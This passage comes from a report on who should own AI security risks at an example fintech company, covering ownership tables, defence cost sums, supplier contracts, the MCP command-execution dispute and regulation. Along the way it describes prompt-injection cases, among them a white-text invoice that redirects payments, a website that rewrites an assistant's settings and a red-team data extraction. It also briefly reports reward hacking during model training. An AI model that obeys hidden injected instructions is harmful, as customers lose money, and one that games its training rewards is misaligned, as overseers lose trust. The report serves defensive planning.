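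Entrekin also warns that when several departments own risks together, "no one will truly own them", and that their leaders are hard to assemble for a quick decision. Both warnings apply to his own council. A committee is useful for deciding how much risk a product manager may accept, but it can't meet quickly enough to switch off an assistant that is sending customers' money to a stranger.

### Split the jobs and name who accepts the risk

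The last option is to give each job to whoever is best placed to do it and have the product manager accept the risk that remains. The consultancy Deloitte argues that companies should name owners and make clear who decides what, even for risks outside the security function. ISACA recommends that one person coordinate the departments and make the key decisions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on a similar division for its guide to AI and cybersecurity. In the preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) say that a human should be responsible for an AI system's actions, and that staff need enough authority and budget to manage these systems. Making a Larkfield engineer answerable for a filter without giving her time to build it would only give the company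 someone to blame.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session in May, proposed four roles:

- **AI developers** build, train and test models.
- **AI deployers** put a system into use and decide how it fits its setting.
- **AI governance** covers the managers and directors with legal and financial authority.
- **End users** use the system within the organisation's rules.

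NIST suggested that organisations could draw up a matrix to show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". The common RACI format records who does each task, who is accountable for it, who gives advice and who needs to know about it.

NIST also warned that jobs vary so much between organisations that a role for every activity could add needless complexity and make flexible guidance look rigid. At Larkfield, the application team and the product manager would both count as deployers, so a matrix that said "deployer" wouldn't settle which of them decides. NIST asked participants whether these were new roles or existing jobs that now require some knowledge of AI. For a company of Larkfield's size, they are almost certainly existing jobs. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page shows that the agency has renamed the project (SI stands for "super intelligence") and is still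 reviewing comments on the draft, so companies don't yet have a final list to rely on.

Larkfield should split the jobs so that it can give the decision about risk to somebody who has to consider both the losses from an attack and the cost of preventing it. Splitting the jobs creates more handovers, any of which can fail, but Larkfield can address this by writing down who does each job. The product manager may also accept risks too readily because she has a launch date to meet, so Larkfield can limit how much risk she may accept alone.

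### How banks separate model risk from cyber risk

Banks have more experience than most companies of making someone other than the developers responsible for checking models. They call the risk of losing money through decisions based on a model "model risk", and many have specialists who manage it. Cyber risk usually has separate rules and staff. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some banks treat AI as a model risk for these specialists, while others treat it as a risk to the whole enterprise that senior leaders should oversee.

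In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends naming the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model. It warns of conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed.

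Larkfield could use those conditions to choose who attacks its classifier. A member of the ML team has the expertise but may lack the independence. The outside firm that tests the servers is independent but may know little about models. A junior security analyst might have both expertise and independence but still be unable to delay a release.

But the US guidance does not mention attackers. One of its main checks compares a model's outputs with what later happened and, like Larkfield's monthly accuracy test, could miss a single fraudster. So a bank's validators could approve a fraud classifier that one criminal can fool every time, while its cyber staff correctly report that nobody has broken into the servers.

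The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. If Larkfield were a large bank, the guidance would cover its fraud classifier but not its invoice assistant. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

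The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, made a similar division in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), leaving cyber risk to existing rules. Its review of selected banks found that model-risk staff often made the final decision on whether a system counted as AI. A number of banks had set up forums where technology, risk, legal and audit staff looked for gaps between their responsibilities. Some had also listed the controls that put their principles into practice and the department responsible for each.

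The regulator later proposed guidelines that brought the two subjects closer together. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists cyber security, data quality, testing and monitoring among the controls proposed for an AI system's whole life. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the regulator issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI. The requirements on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later.

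### Larkfield's ownership table

A framework that the US Treasury released for banks in 2026 has 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. But Larkfield can start with six defences. The security team looks for flaws in all six, and the table shows who does the other four jobs.

| Defence | Owner, who chooses the mitigation | Does the work | Pays the cost | Accepts the remaining risk |
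|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training-data checks** (classifier) | Head of ML | Data team | Head of payments | Head of payments |
| **Model testing** (both) | Head of ML for the classifier, head of applications for the assistant | The owner's team, using attacks that security designs | Head of payments for the classifier, product manager for the assistant | Head of payments for the classifier, product manager for the assistant |
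| **Input filtering** (assistant) | Head of applications | Application team | Product manager | Product manager |
| **Tool permissions** (assistant) | Head of applications | Application team | Product manager | Product manager |
| **Monitoring** (both) | Head of security | Security team, using records from the ML and application teams | Head of security | Head of payments for the classifier, product manager for the assistant |
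| **Shutdown** (both) | Head of security | Application team builds the switch, and the security engineer on call uses it | Head of payments for the classifier, product manager for the assistant | Head of payments for the classifier, product manager for the assistant |

The real table should have people's names in it, with a deputy for each. The head of payments is listed in place of a product manager because Larkfield doesn't sell the classifier as a product. She runs the service that the classifier protects, and her budget covers both the fraud losses and the cost of reviewing held payments.

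The data team runs the checks on training data, but the head of ML owns them because the harm shows up in her model. She might ask for an alert when a group of new accounts makes only small payments that all end up labelled honest.

Larkfield rents the model from a supplier. Whatever tests the supplier has run, someone must still test the assistant, because the supplier has never seen it connected to Larkfield's payment system.

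Shutting down an AI system needs an owner who can act at any hour. In ISACA's 2026 poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. Larkfield's audit found that only the product manager could stop the assistant, and only in office hours. Under the new table, the engineer on call may stop it on suspicion, and the product manager decides when to restart it. During an hour's shutdown customers would have to enter their own invoices, but a hijacked assistant left running for that hour could cost them money.

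The classifier needs a fallback before anyone can safely switch it off. The application team should write simple rules in advance, such as a limit on payments to new accounts, so the engineer on call can switch to them.

Once each defence has an owner, the company can act on the researcher's white-text invoice. The engineer on call disables the assistant's payment requests that afternoon. The head of applications decides that any request naming an unapproved account must wait for the customer's approval, and her team writes the rule. The product manager has to accept that some genuine invoices will take longer to pay. She also has to accept the risks that remain, such as a customer approving a criminal's account without checking it.

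### One defence and five budgets

Choosing a defence for the classifier is harder, because the one that looks best also stops honest payments. Suppose Larkfield has grown to 1,000,000 payments a month. All figures in this example are invented.

The ML team proposes a stricter version of the classifier. It would falsely flag another 0.5% of payments, adding 5,000 reviews a month. Each review costs $4 in staff time, so the defence would cost $20,000 a month. A successful evasion would cost Larkfield $150,000, and the security team estimates a 10% chance of one each month, so the expected loss without the defence is $15,000 a month.

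Even if the defence stopped every evasion, it would cost $5,000 a month more than it saved. It would break even if the monthly chance of an attack were 13.3% (20,000 ÷ 150,000), and Larkfield should pay for it if the chance is higher than that.

No defence stops everything, however. A defence that costs C a month and stops a share e of evasions is worth buying if e × p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of a successful evasion without the defence and L is the resulting loss. The break-even chance is therefore C ÷ (e × L). If the stricter classifier stops 80% of evasions, the break-even chance rises to 16.7%. If it stops only half, perhaps because the fraudster changes his method, the break-even chance is 26.7%.

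The 10% estimate is also much less certain than it looks. Suppose Larkfield has gone a year without a successful evasion. The chance of that is 28% if the monthly risk is 10% (0.9¹²), and 18% if the risk is 13.3%. Larkfield therefore can't tell from a year's records which side of the break-even point it is on. It also can't be sure that no evasion succeeded, because nobody was looking for attacks on the classifier.

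People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about the decision because it affects them differently. For the ML team, 5,000 extra mistakes lower the classifier's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. If 500 payments evaded the classifier, its accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points, and at a 10% chance of that happening, the expected loss is 0.005 points. The table again assumes that the defence works fully.

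| Whose costs count | Monthly cost of the defence | Expected monthly saving | Buy it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| **ML team**, which has an accuracy target | 0.5 points of accuracy | 0.005 points of accuracy | No |
| **Security team**, which answers for successful attacks | $0 | $15,000 | Yes |
| **Review staff**, who have a fixed budget | $20,000 | $0 | No |
| **Larkfield as a whole** | $20,000 | $15,000 | No |
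| **Larkfield and its customers**, if customers lose a further $60,000 in each attack | $20,000 plus the cost of delays to customers | $21,000 | Only if the delays cost customers less than $1,000 in total |

Neither the ML team nor the security team should make this decision alone. The ML team would turn down the defence even if an attack were certain every month. The security team would buy it even if the chance were one in a thousand, since the reviews cost it nothing. The ML team's answer matches the company's here, but the team would still say no if the chance of attack rose above 13.3%, the point at which the defence becomes worthwhile for the company.

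The last row is the hardest to settle. Larkfield's accounts don't include money that customers lose and don't get back, so somebody has to insist on counting it. But honest customers also suffer when Larkfield holds their payments. If each of the 5,000 delays costs a customer more than 20 cents, the defence isn't worth it even when customers' fraud losses are counted.

The head of payments can see most of these costs, and she may notice another option. Larkfield could hold only small first-time payments to old accounts, instead of making the whole classifier stricter. Suppose this adds 1,000 reviews, at $4,000 a month, and stops half of the evasions. It would save an expected $7,500 a month, for a net gain of $3,500, and would break even at a monthly chance of only 5.3%. She makes the decision, but she needs the security team to describe the fraudster's method and the ML team to estimate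 the false alarms.

### Put the accepted risk in writing

The narrower hold leaves half of the expected loss in place, and the head of payments now has to accept it or ask for more protection. If she does neither, Larkfield runs the same risk without anyone having decided to. Security teams call a recorded decision of this sort risk acceptance. Hers might read:

> A fraudster can get small payments to old accounts past the classifier. From 1 November we will hold the riskiest of these payments, and we expect this to stop about half of such attacks. I accept an expected loss of $7,500 a month and a possible loss of $150,000 from one attack. I will review this on 1 February, or immediately if we confirm an attack or the number of payments doubles.

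The record gives the possible loss as well as the expected one because a rare but very large loss can have a low expected cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $7.5 million also has an expected cost of $7,500, but losing that much could put a small company out of business. Megas and colleagues recommend that organisations include AI risks in their formal statements of how much risk they will take, and that they revisit the limits often because attacks and defences change. Larkfield's directors might let the head of payments and the product manager each accept up to $10,000 a month in expected losses and $200,000 from a single incident. The directors would decide whether to accept anything larger.

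The limits also help with the product manager's launch date. If the head of security thinks she has underestimated a risk, he should be able to send the decision to the directors before the launch. He shouldn't be able to veto the launch, since he would bear none of the cost of stopping it. No manager at Larkfield should accept a loss on behalf of customers who don't know about it. If the product manager wants to leave them exposed, she should tell them or promise to refund them, which would bring the loss back into Larkfield's accounts.

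Every decision to accept a risk needs an end date, because the person who signed it may leave and the product may change. If nobody has renewed the head of payments' decision by 1 February, the company should reopen the investigator's report with its original severity and a new deadline.

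## Divide the defence between model supplier, application builder and user

Larkfield's ownership table lists only people who work for Larkfield, which is enough for the fraud classifier because Larkfield collected the data, trained the model and runs it. The invoice assistant also depends on outsiders, including the supplier of its language model, which can retrain the model but doesn't know what Larkfield has connected to it. Larkfield decides what the assistant may do but can't change the model. If a criminal sends a white-text invoice, the customer loses the money, though she controls neither the model nor its permissions.

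### When the supplier can't patch the model

A software vendor normally fixes a flaw and sends every customer the same patch. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected this to work badly for machine learning. They wrote that a vendor might leave a known flaw in place because a complete fix may not exist, retraining may cost too much, the repaired model may perform worse, or protection against one attack may make another easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none.

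In one competition to protect image classifiers against altered pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. It needed extra training on more than a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but judged it not serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A supplier facing that cost would be unlikely to retrain a model to save one customer from a $150,000 theft, but it might if thousands of customers had the same problem.

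Lohn and Hoffman concluded that responsibility for mitigation would shift from vendors to users. They compared such models with software that its maker no longer supports, such as Windows XP, which left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. Anyone who keeps using such software takes on the risk, so Lohn and Hoffman wanted researchers to warn users as well as vendors about flaws. They also told organisations that deploy machine learning to expect to need larger security teams.

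One objection to shifting the defence towards users is that they can't inspect or change a rented model. The strength of this objection depends on the user. Lohn and Hoffman use the word both for organisations with security teams and for a person deciding whether her phone should unlock when it recognises her face. Larkfield is a user of the supplier's model, and the bakery is a user of Larkfield's assistant. The shift makes sense for Larkfield, which can take away the assistant's payment tool, hold requests that name new accounts and record what the model does. It makes very little sense for the bakery, which can disconnect its mailbox or check each payment but can't see white text on a white background and has never read the assistant's instructions.

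Lohn and Hoffman were also making a prediction. A supplier that can't patch its model still has other responsibilities. It can test which attacks work on the model, measure how often they succeed and tell the companies that build on it. Without that information, Larkfield has to guess which permissions are safe.

The brief is out of date in describing attacks on ML systems as unreliable and more useful as warnings than as weapons. It appeared in March 2022, before companies connected language models to mailboxes and code. The attacks on three coding agents that Guan published in 2026 needed only a title or a comment.

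### How cloud companies divide the work

Companies had a similar argument when they began to rent computers from cloud providers, and they settled it with a shared-responsibility model. As Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* explains, the provider secures the cloud, including the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. The customer secures what it puts there, including its data, user accounts, settings and applications.

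How much a customer must secure depends on the type of service. A customer that rents bare machines must secure nearly everything that runs on them. On a managed platform, the provider does more of the work. A customer that rents finished software has the least to do, but it still decides who may log in and what data they enter.

Security Boulevard's article, an opinion piece from a security vendor, applies this to AI. The maker of a chatbot would secure the service, and its customers would control access and decide what to type in. For assistants that accept plug-ins, the maker would enforce permissions and customers would vet the plug-ins. A company that builds its own agent on a rented model, as Larkfield did, would be responsible for the agent's design and the flow of data through it. The model's supplier would remain responsible for its integrity and built-in safeguards.

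The author's company had reported flaws in several AI tools and says that vendors "almost universally" told it the problem wasn't theirs. They called prompt injection, among other things, out of scope. But more of the policies that Piao and colleagues read accept reports of prompt injection than reject them.

The cloud comparison is weak where both sides could have stopped a theft, because asking which side failed then doesn't settle much. In a cloud service, investigators can often tell whose side failed, because the provider's hardware and the customer's settings do separate jobs. If an employee makes a folder public, the customer is at fault. In the invoice assistant, a stranger's e-mail passes through Larkfield's software into the supplier's model, and the model's answer returns through the same software as a payment request. A better model might have ignored the hidden instruction, and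 better software would have held the payment anyway.

### Where prompt injection belongs

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more detailed division, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. It has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI said in its announcement that it wants to end the cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model.

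CoSAI works through a prompt injection that gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data, and gives each of four parties something to answer for:

- **The model provider** answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** answers for the isolation that keeps an attack on one customer from spreading to others.
- **The application developer** answers for checking inputs and for controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
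- **The deploying organisation** answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

Larkfield is both the application developer and the deploying organisation, so it has two of the four jobs. It remains responsible for both even if it proves that the model was easy to fool. The supplier still has to disclose any weakness it knows about, even if Larkfield should have limited the damage.

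CoSAI also assigns responsibility for each kind of text that goes into a model. In finished software, the customer is responsible for what she types, and the application developer for documents that the software retrieves. An incoming invoice fits better with the retrieved documents, even though it arrives in the customer's own mailbox, because a stranger wrote it and the assistant fetched it. That would make it Larkfield's responsibility.

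Larkfield can remain accountable even when a customer approves the agent's action. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, for those that only provide information, to level 5, for those that act without supervision. At levels 0 and 1, the user is mainly accountable for what the agent does. At level 2, where a person approves the agent's plans, accountability moves to the application developer, who has to build an approval step that works. If Larkfield's approval screen shows "Pay invoice 417" but leaves out the new bank details, Larkfield is still accountable when the customer clicks yes.

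The framework isn't always consistent with its own principle. Its table for different cloud services marks many layers as "shared" for the customer and "provider-managed" for the provider. For a managed platform, the closest match to Larkfield's arrangement with its supplier, the table also marks retrieved documents as "shared". Two companies could read that entry and each expect the other to filter the invoices. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, so adopting the framework wouldn't entitle Larkfield to anything from its supplier.

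The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which publishes security guidance for cloud services, has a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. According to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, the catalogue sets out how responsibility for each control is divided among the companies involved. Version 1.1 has 247 controls and places prompt injection in a domain called Model Security, alongside poisoning and the protection of a model's weights (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

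The domain in that heading groups controls by subject without assigning them to anyone, though a manager could take it to mean that the model supplier deals with prompt injection. An RSA Conference article assigns prompt filtering and input validation to the application provider, and guardrails during operation to the company that coordinates the models and tools. It makes the model provider responsible for checking the training data and securing any further training.

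| Source | Where it places prompt injection | What this means for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| **CoSAI** | Across four parties, each with its own controls | Limit what the assistant can reach, check inputs and plan for incidents |
| **Cloud Security Alliance** | Under Model Security | Look up who is responsible for each control |
| **RSA Conference** | Mainly with the application provider and the coordinating service | Filter what goes in and restrict what the assistant does |
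| **Security Boulevard** | No fixed place, since the split depends on the service | Answer for the assistant's design and data flows |

CoSAI's version is the most useful for the white-text invoice because it allows several parties to have work on the same incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) adds the task of checking the supplier's work, which Larkfield could easily neglect. Under CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), customers are supposed to read a provider's independent assessments, track critical findings and verify that the provider's repairs deal with the risk in their own use of the service. For instance, a supplier might stop its model from obeying white text on a web page, but Larkfield would still have to test it with an invoice.

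### A local server that runs any command

A dispute in April 2026 showed how responsibility can pass down a chain of builders. It concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An application can use MCP to exchange messages with a small program, called a server, on the same computer. To start the server, the application gives a command to MCP's official software kit, and the kit runs the command.

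The kit runs any command it receives. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. If a product lets strangers influence the command, they can run whatever they like on the computer. The kit returns an error if the command doesn't start a working server, but only after running the command. OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. In the code editor Windsurf, text from a malicious website could make the assistant rewrite its own MCP settings, and the new command ran without another click from the user.

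OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes the replies, Anthropic called the design an explicit part of how local servers work and said that "this design does represent a secure default". OX adds that Anthropic held developers responsible for cleaning up any input. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building on language models, also said this was the job of the application's author. The maintainers of FastMCP, another toolkit, said that it started programs by design because the MCP specification required it.

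There are good arguments for Anthropic's position. The function's purpose is to start a program, and the kit can't determine which programs a user wants. According to a Model Context Protocol site's summary of the project's security policy, a malicious server can already run code because somebody chose to run the server. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes the maintainers' main concern as flexibility, since a universal standard can't strictly limit what developers build. In its own technical account, OX calls passing a user's input straight into the command "bad practice", which implies that a careful developer can use the kit safely.

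OX's best argument is that the kit gives a careless developer no warning. It suggested letting developers list the permitted commands in advance, or making them set a flag to allow unsafe commands. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* notes that the maintainers' security guidance already treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for explicit consent and isolation. But a developer who copies an example into a program may never open the guidance.

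A change to the protocol would have protected users only once each product adopted the new version, so OX's claim that it would have "instantly protected" millions of them is too strong. A list of permitted commands can also fail. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had one, and OX got past it by misusing a permitted command. The flag wouldn't stop anyone determined to ignore it, but it would force the developer to make a decision and give a reviewer something to search for.

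OX cites more than 150 million downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many products let strangers choose the command. It also cites up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, though flyingpenguin reports that this number is an estimate and that OX confirmed 7,374 public servers. OX's table lists ten products but only nine CVE numbers, because two products share one. When OX published, three of the ten products had patches, one had a warning and the other six were marked only as reported.

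All ten entries are for products built on MCP, not for the protocol itself. That fits the CVE Program's rule that each insecure product gets its own CVE number when a secure way to use the shared function exists. Anthropic could reasonably deny that its kit had a vulnerability, but it had less justification for leaving the kit unchanged. Adding a visible warning would have been little work for its maintainers compared with the 30 or more separate disclosures OX made downstream.

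It is also hard to say who could order the change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation the previous December, a month before OX got in touch. If Larkfield connects its assistant to the payment system through MCP, it won't have a supplier contract for the standard. Its application team should write the start-up command into the software and make sure nothing in an e-mail can alter it.

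### What official texts require

Official rules could settle some of this, but they use different categories of company and often leave out small services like Larkfield's.

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It gives duties to developers, who create or adapt models and systems, and to system operators, who put them into use. One company can be both. The code covers flaws in a model's behaviour, since it lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. When developers find a threat they can't resolve, they should tell system operators, who should then tell users. This is close to what Lohn and Hoffman asked for. Developers should also help operators prepare for model changes, for example by offering previews and fixed versions.

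ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in April 2025 and announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary, but Larkfield can make its requirements binding on the supplier by citing it in a contract.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs, with measures where appropriate against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider of the complete high-risk system is responsible for meeting this requirement. It must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical help it needs from them.

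These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They may never apply to Larkfield, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include reading invoices. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness, but it excludes detecting financial fraud.

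Other articles require suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on these models documentation of what the models can and can't do. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them against attack and report serious incidents. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the reporting rules describe incidents by their harm and don't require suppliers to give details of any security cause. A report could therefore state that customers lost money without mentioning the hidden instruction that caused the loss.

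The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't require a faulty line of code, so a product's susceptibility to indirect prompt injection should qualify, but an ordinary wrong answer would not. The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, publish a contact address for reports and keep a list of the product's software components. If it finds a vulnerability in someone else's component, it must tell the component's maintainer and protect its own product.

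| Text | Who has duties | Legal force and timing | Does it reach a model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK code and ETSI standard** | Developers and system operators, among others | Voluntary, available now | Yes, including indirect prompt injection |
| **AI Act, Article 15** | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, including poisoning and evasion |
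| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Mainly manufacturers of products with digital elements | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Yes, if an attacker can exploit the flaw in a covered product |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But the Act generally leaves out services that people use only through a website. If Larkfield sold a phone app in the EU that depended on the assistant, the Act would probably cover both the app and the remote service behind it. As long as the assistant remains a web service, Larkfield has to get most of these protections by contract.

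### A contract for the invoice assistant

The contract should cover what Larkfield can't do without the supplier's help. The times below are suggestions for a service that handles money.

| Subject | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | Return an exact version identifier with every answer, and keep that version available for 90 days after a replacement appears |
| **Notice of changes** | Give 30 days' notice of a new version or a change to built-in filters and instructions, or immediate notice of an emergency security change |
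| **Reporting address** | Staff a security address that accepts reports of prompt injection, whether or not the supplier's bounty programme pays for them |
| **Response times** | Reply within four hours if an attacker is taking customers' money and within two working days otherwise, with advice on mitigation even if there is no fix |
| **Switching off** | Let Larkfield stop or change version at any time, and phone its on-call engineer before suspending the service, or at once after an emergency suspension |
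| **Evidence** | Share results of attack tests and a list of known weaknesses for each version |

Version identifiers matter because a change of model can undo Larkfield's testing even if Larkfield's software stays the same. Suppose a malicious invoice works on the current version once in 100 attempts. A criminal who sends it to 20 customers has about an 18% chance of robbing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the supplier then releases a version on which the invoice works once in 10 attempts, that chance rises to about 88%. A supplier that uses the same product name for both versions may not know it has caused a problem, since the new version could do better on all of its ordinary tests.

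Bieringer and colleagues recommend recording exact identifiers wherever a company reuses a model or data, so that people can check the components above and below theirs in the supply chain. They also suggest AI bills of materials, or AIBOMs, which list the parts of an AI system much as an ingredients label lists the contents of food. For the invoice assistant, the list would include:

- the supplier's model, with its exact version and the dates when Larkfield used it
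- Larkfield's standing instructions to the model, with a version number of their own
- the software that connects the assistant to mailboxes and the payment system
- any input filters, and any data or other models that Larkfield adds later.

When the researcher's report arrives, Larkfield can look up the time of her test and find out which version of each part was running. It can repeat the attack on that combination, then change one part at a time. If the attack works only with the newest model, the supplier needs to know, because other companies that use the model may be exposed. If it works with every model Larkfield tries, changing supplier won't help.

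Bieringer and colleagues emphasise that the person reporting a flaw also needs access to the identifier. That person may be an ordinary user, such as a customer who won't know which language model read her invoice. Larkfield could print a reference number beside each action the assistant takes and use it to look up the component list. This would also avoid publishing details that help attackers.

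A component list can't always establish the cause, so Larkfield and its supplier should agree that each will start its own mitigation before they settle who was at fault. Otherwise, the supplier could spend a month asking for proof while customers keep losing money.

The contract should give several people the power to stop the assistant. The supplier may need to suspend its model if somebody is attacking it. Larkfield's on-call engineer must be able to stop the assistant without the supplier's permission. A customer should be able to disconnect her mailbox or turn off payment requests herself. CoSAI asks application developers to build override mechanisms, and asks the organisations that use the applications to define who may override them. It also asks for a documented override test every quarter for agents whose plans a person approves or whose work a person supervises. Larkfield should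 include a suspension by the supplier in those tests, to confirm that the assistant stops sending requests and doesn't repeat old ones when the model comes back.

A small company may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, but it can compare suppliers on these points first and protect itself where the terms fall short. If the supplier won't promise notice of changes, Larkfield can run a set of malicious invoices against the model every night in a test account and have the on-call engineer disable payment requests if the attacks' success rate jumps. If the supplier rejects reports of prompt injection as out of scope, Larkfield should assume it must deal with such attacks alone and give the assistant fewer permissions.

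Larkfield's terms with its customers need the same attention. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot misstated its bereavement policy. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, but a customer who loses money through Larkfield's assistant will also claim against Larkfield, not a supplier she has never heard of. The terms should say how to report a suspicious payment, how to turn the assistant off and when Larkfield will refund a loss. They shouldn't require customers to detect hidden text.

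## Put security expertise where models are built

Larkfield's ownership table makes the head of ML responsible for testing the fraud classifier, using attacks the security team designs. But nobody on the security team has built a fraud model, and the ML team has no experience attacking one. Larkfield could train an employee, hire a specialist or pay outsiders. It also has to decide whether that person should work inside the ML team or apart from it.

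### Why a separate team finds out late

An attack on a model can begin in one team's work and cause damage in another's. If a fraudster poisons Larkfield's training data with legitimate payments, the data team labels them correctly, the ML team sees no loss of accuracy, and months later the security team sees only valid payments. No team has made an obvious mistake, but someone who understood poisoning and could see all three stages might have noticed the pattern before the first fraud.

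Misunderstandings also last longer when the teams work apart. Of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed, only one, who worked in defence, had colleagues with expertise in both security and machine learning. An engineer at a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models believed that an attacker could craft misleading inputs only after getting deep into the company's systems. In fact, ordinary access to the model is enough. Several participants formed similar misconceptions while the interviewers were explaining the attacks, and gave them up only after a detailed discussion. Written guidance is therefore unlikely to replace a colleague who can answer questions.

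Late reviews also limit how a company can fix a model. If a tester finds a flaw a week before launch, there may be no time to collect new data and retrain, so the company has to delay the release or add a rule outside the model to guard against the flaw.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from a much larger model, although no attacker was involved. The problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards during training without doing the task it was set. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff saw signs of it while training Mythos Preview and reverted to a copy of the model from three days earlier. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, they had not detected reward hacking until late in training.

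Larkfield would save less by looking for flaws early, because it retrains its classifier every month anyway. If a reviewer finds a flaw too late for October's model, the ML team can deal with it in November's, but fraudsters get an extra month to exploit it.

### Seven recommendations for companies

Mink and colleagues end their study with advice on both staffing and training:

1. Support security champions in ML teams. A security champion is a member of a development team who promotes security within it without being a full-time specialist. A company can recruit champions, or it can find people who already care about security and give them recognition and chances to learn.
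2. Create a specialist role for ML security. Champions may lack the knowledge or resources to build a defence, so ML teams need an expert to consult.
3. If a specialist costs too much, teach someone on the security team more about machine learning. That person could still handle simpler measures, such as removing sensitive records from training data.
4. Put security steps into the normal ML process and set time aside for them. The steps might include listing likely attacks during design and discussing them in regular team meetings.
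5. Assign responsibility for attacks on models explicitly, whichever staffing a company chooses. Otherwise, people will put their other assigned work first.
6. Teach every ML practitioner the basics, including defences as well as attacks.
7. Provide tools that are easy to use, starting with lightweight monitoring, which doesn't reduce a model's accuracy.

The seventh recommendation depends partly on the first two. Free tools for testing models against attack already existed, but none of the participants knew of any. Earlier research found that software developers are most likely to adopt a security tool when someone they know recommends it.

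Mink and colleagues based this advice on the obstacles that participants described and on research into ordinary software teams, but did not test it in a company. The first three recommendations are about whom to employ and where to put them. The fifth is the cheapest, and Larkfield has largely followed it by drawing up the ownership table.

### Four ways to staff the work

The table compares four choices for a company with a few ML teams.

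| Choice | Cost | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Champion** | Part of one engineer's week | Low, since the champion shares the team's deadlines | Sees one team's data and training every day, but has limited expertise |
| **Embedded security engineer** | A specialist's salary, which two or three teams might share | Moderate if the engineer reports to the head of security, low if to the head of ML | Sees one team's work from start to finish and can help build defences |
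| **Central red team** | Several specialists' salaries | High, since it has no part in building the product | Covers many products, each for a short time |
| **Outside testers** | A fee for each test | High, though the company chooses what they may attack | Cover one product at a time, and only what the company shows them |

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the central team at Microsoft, where they work. The company set up the team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training text to identify the application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A tester who knew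 only about models or only about servers might not have completed the attack.

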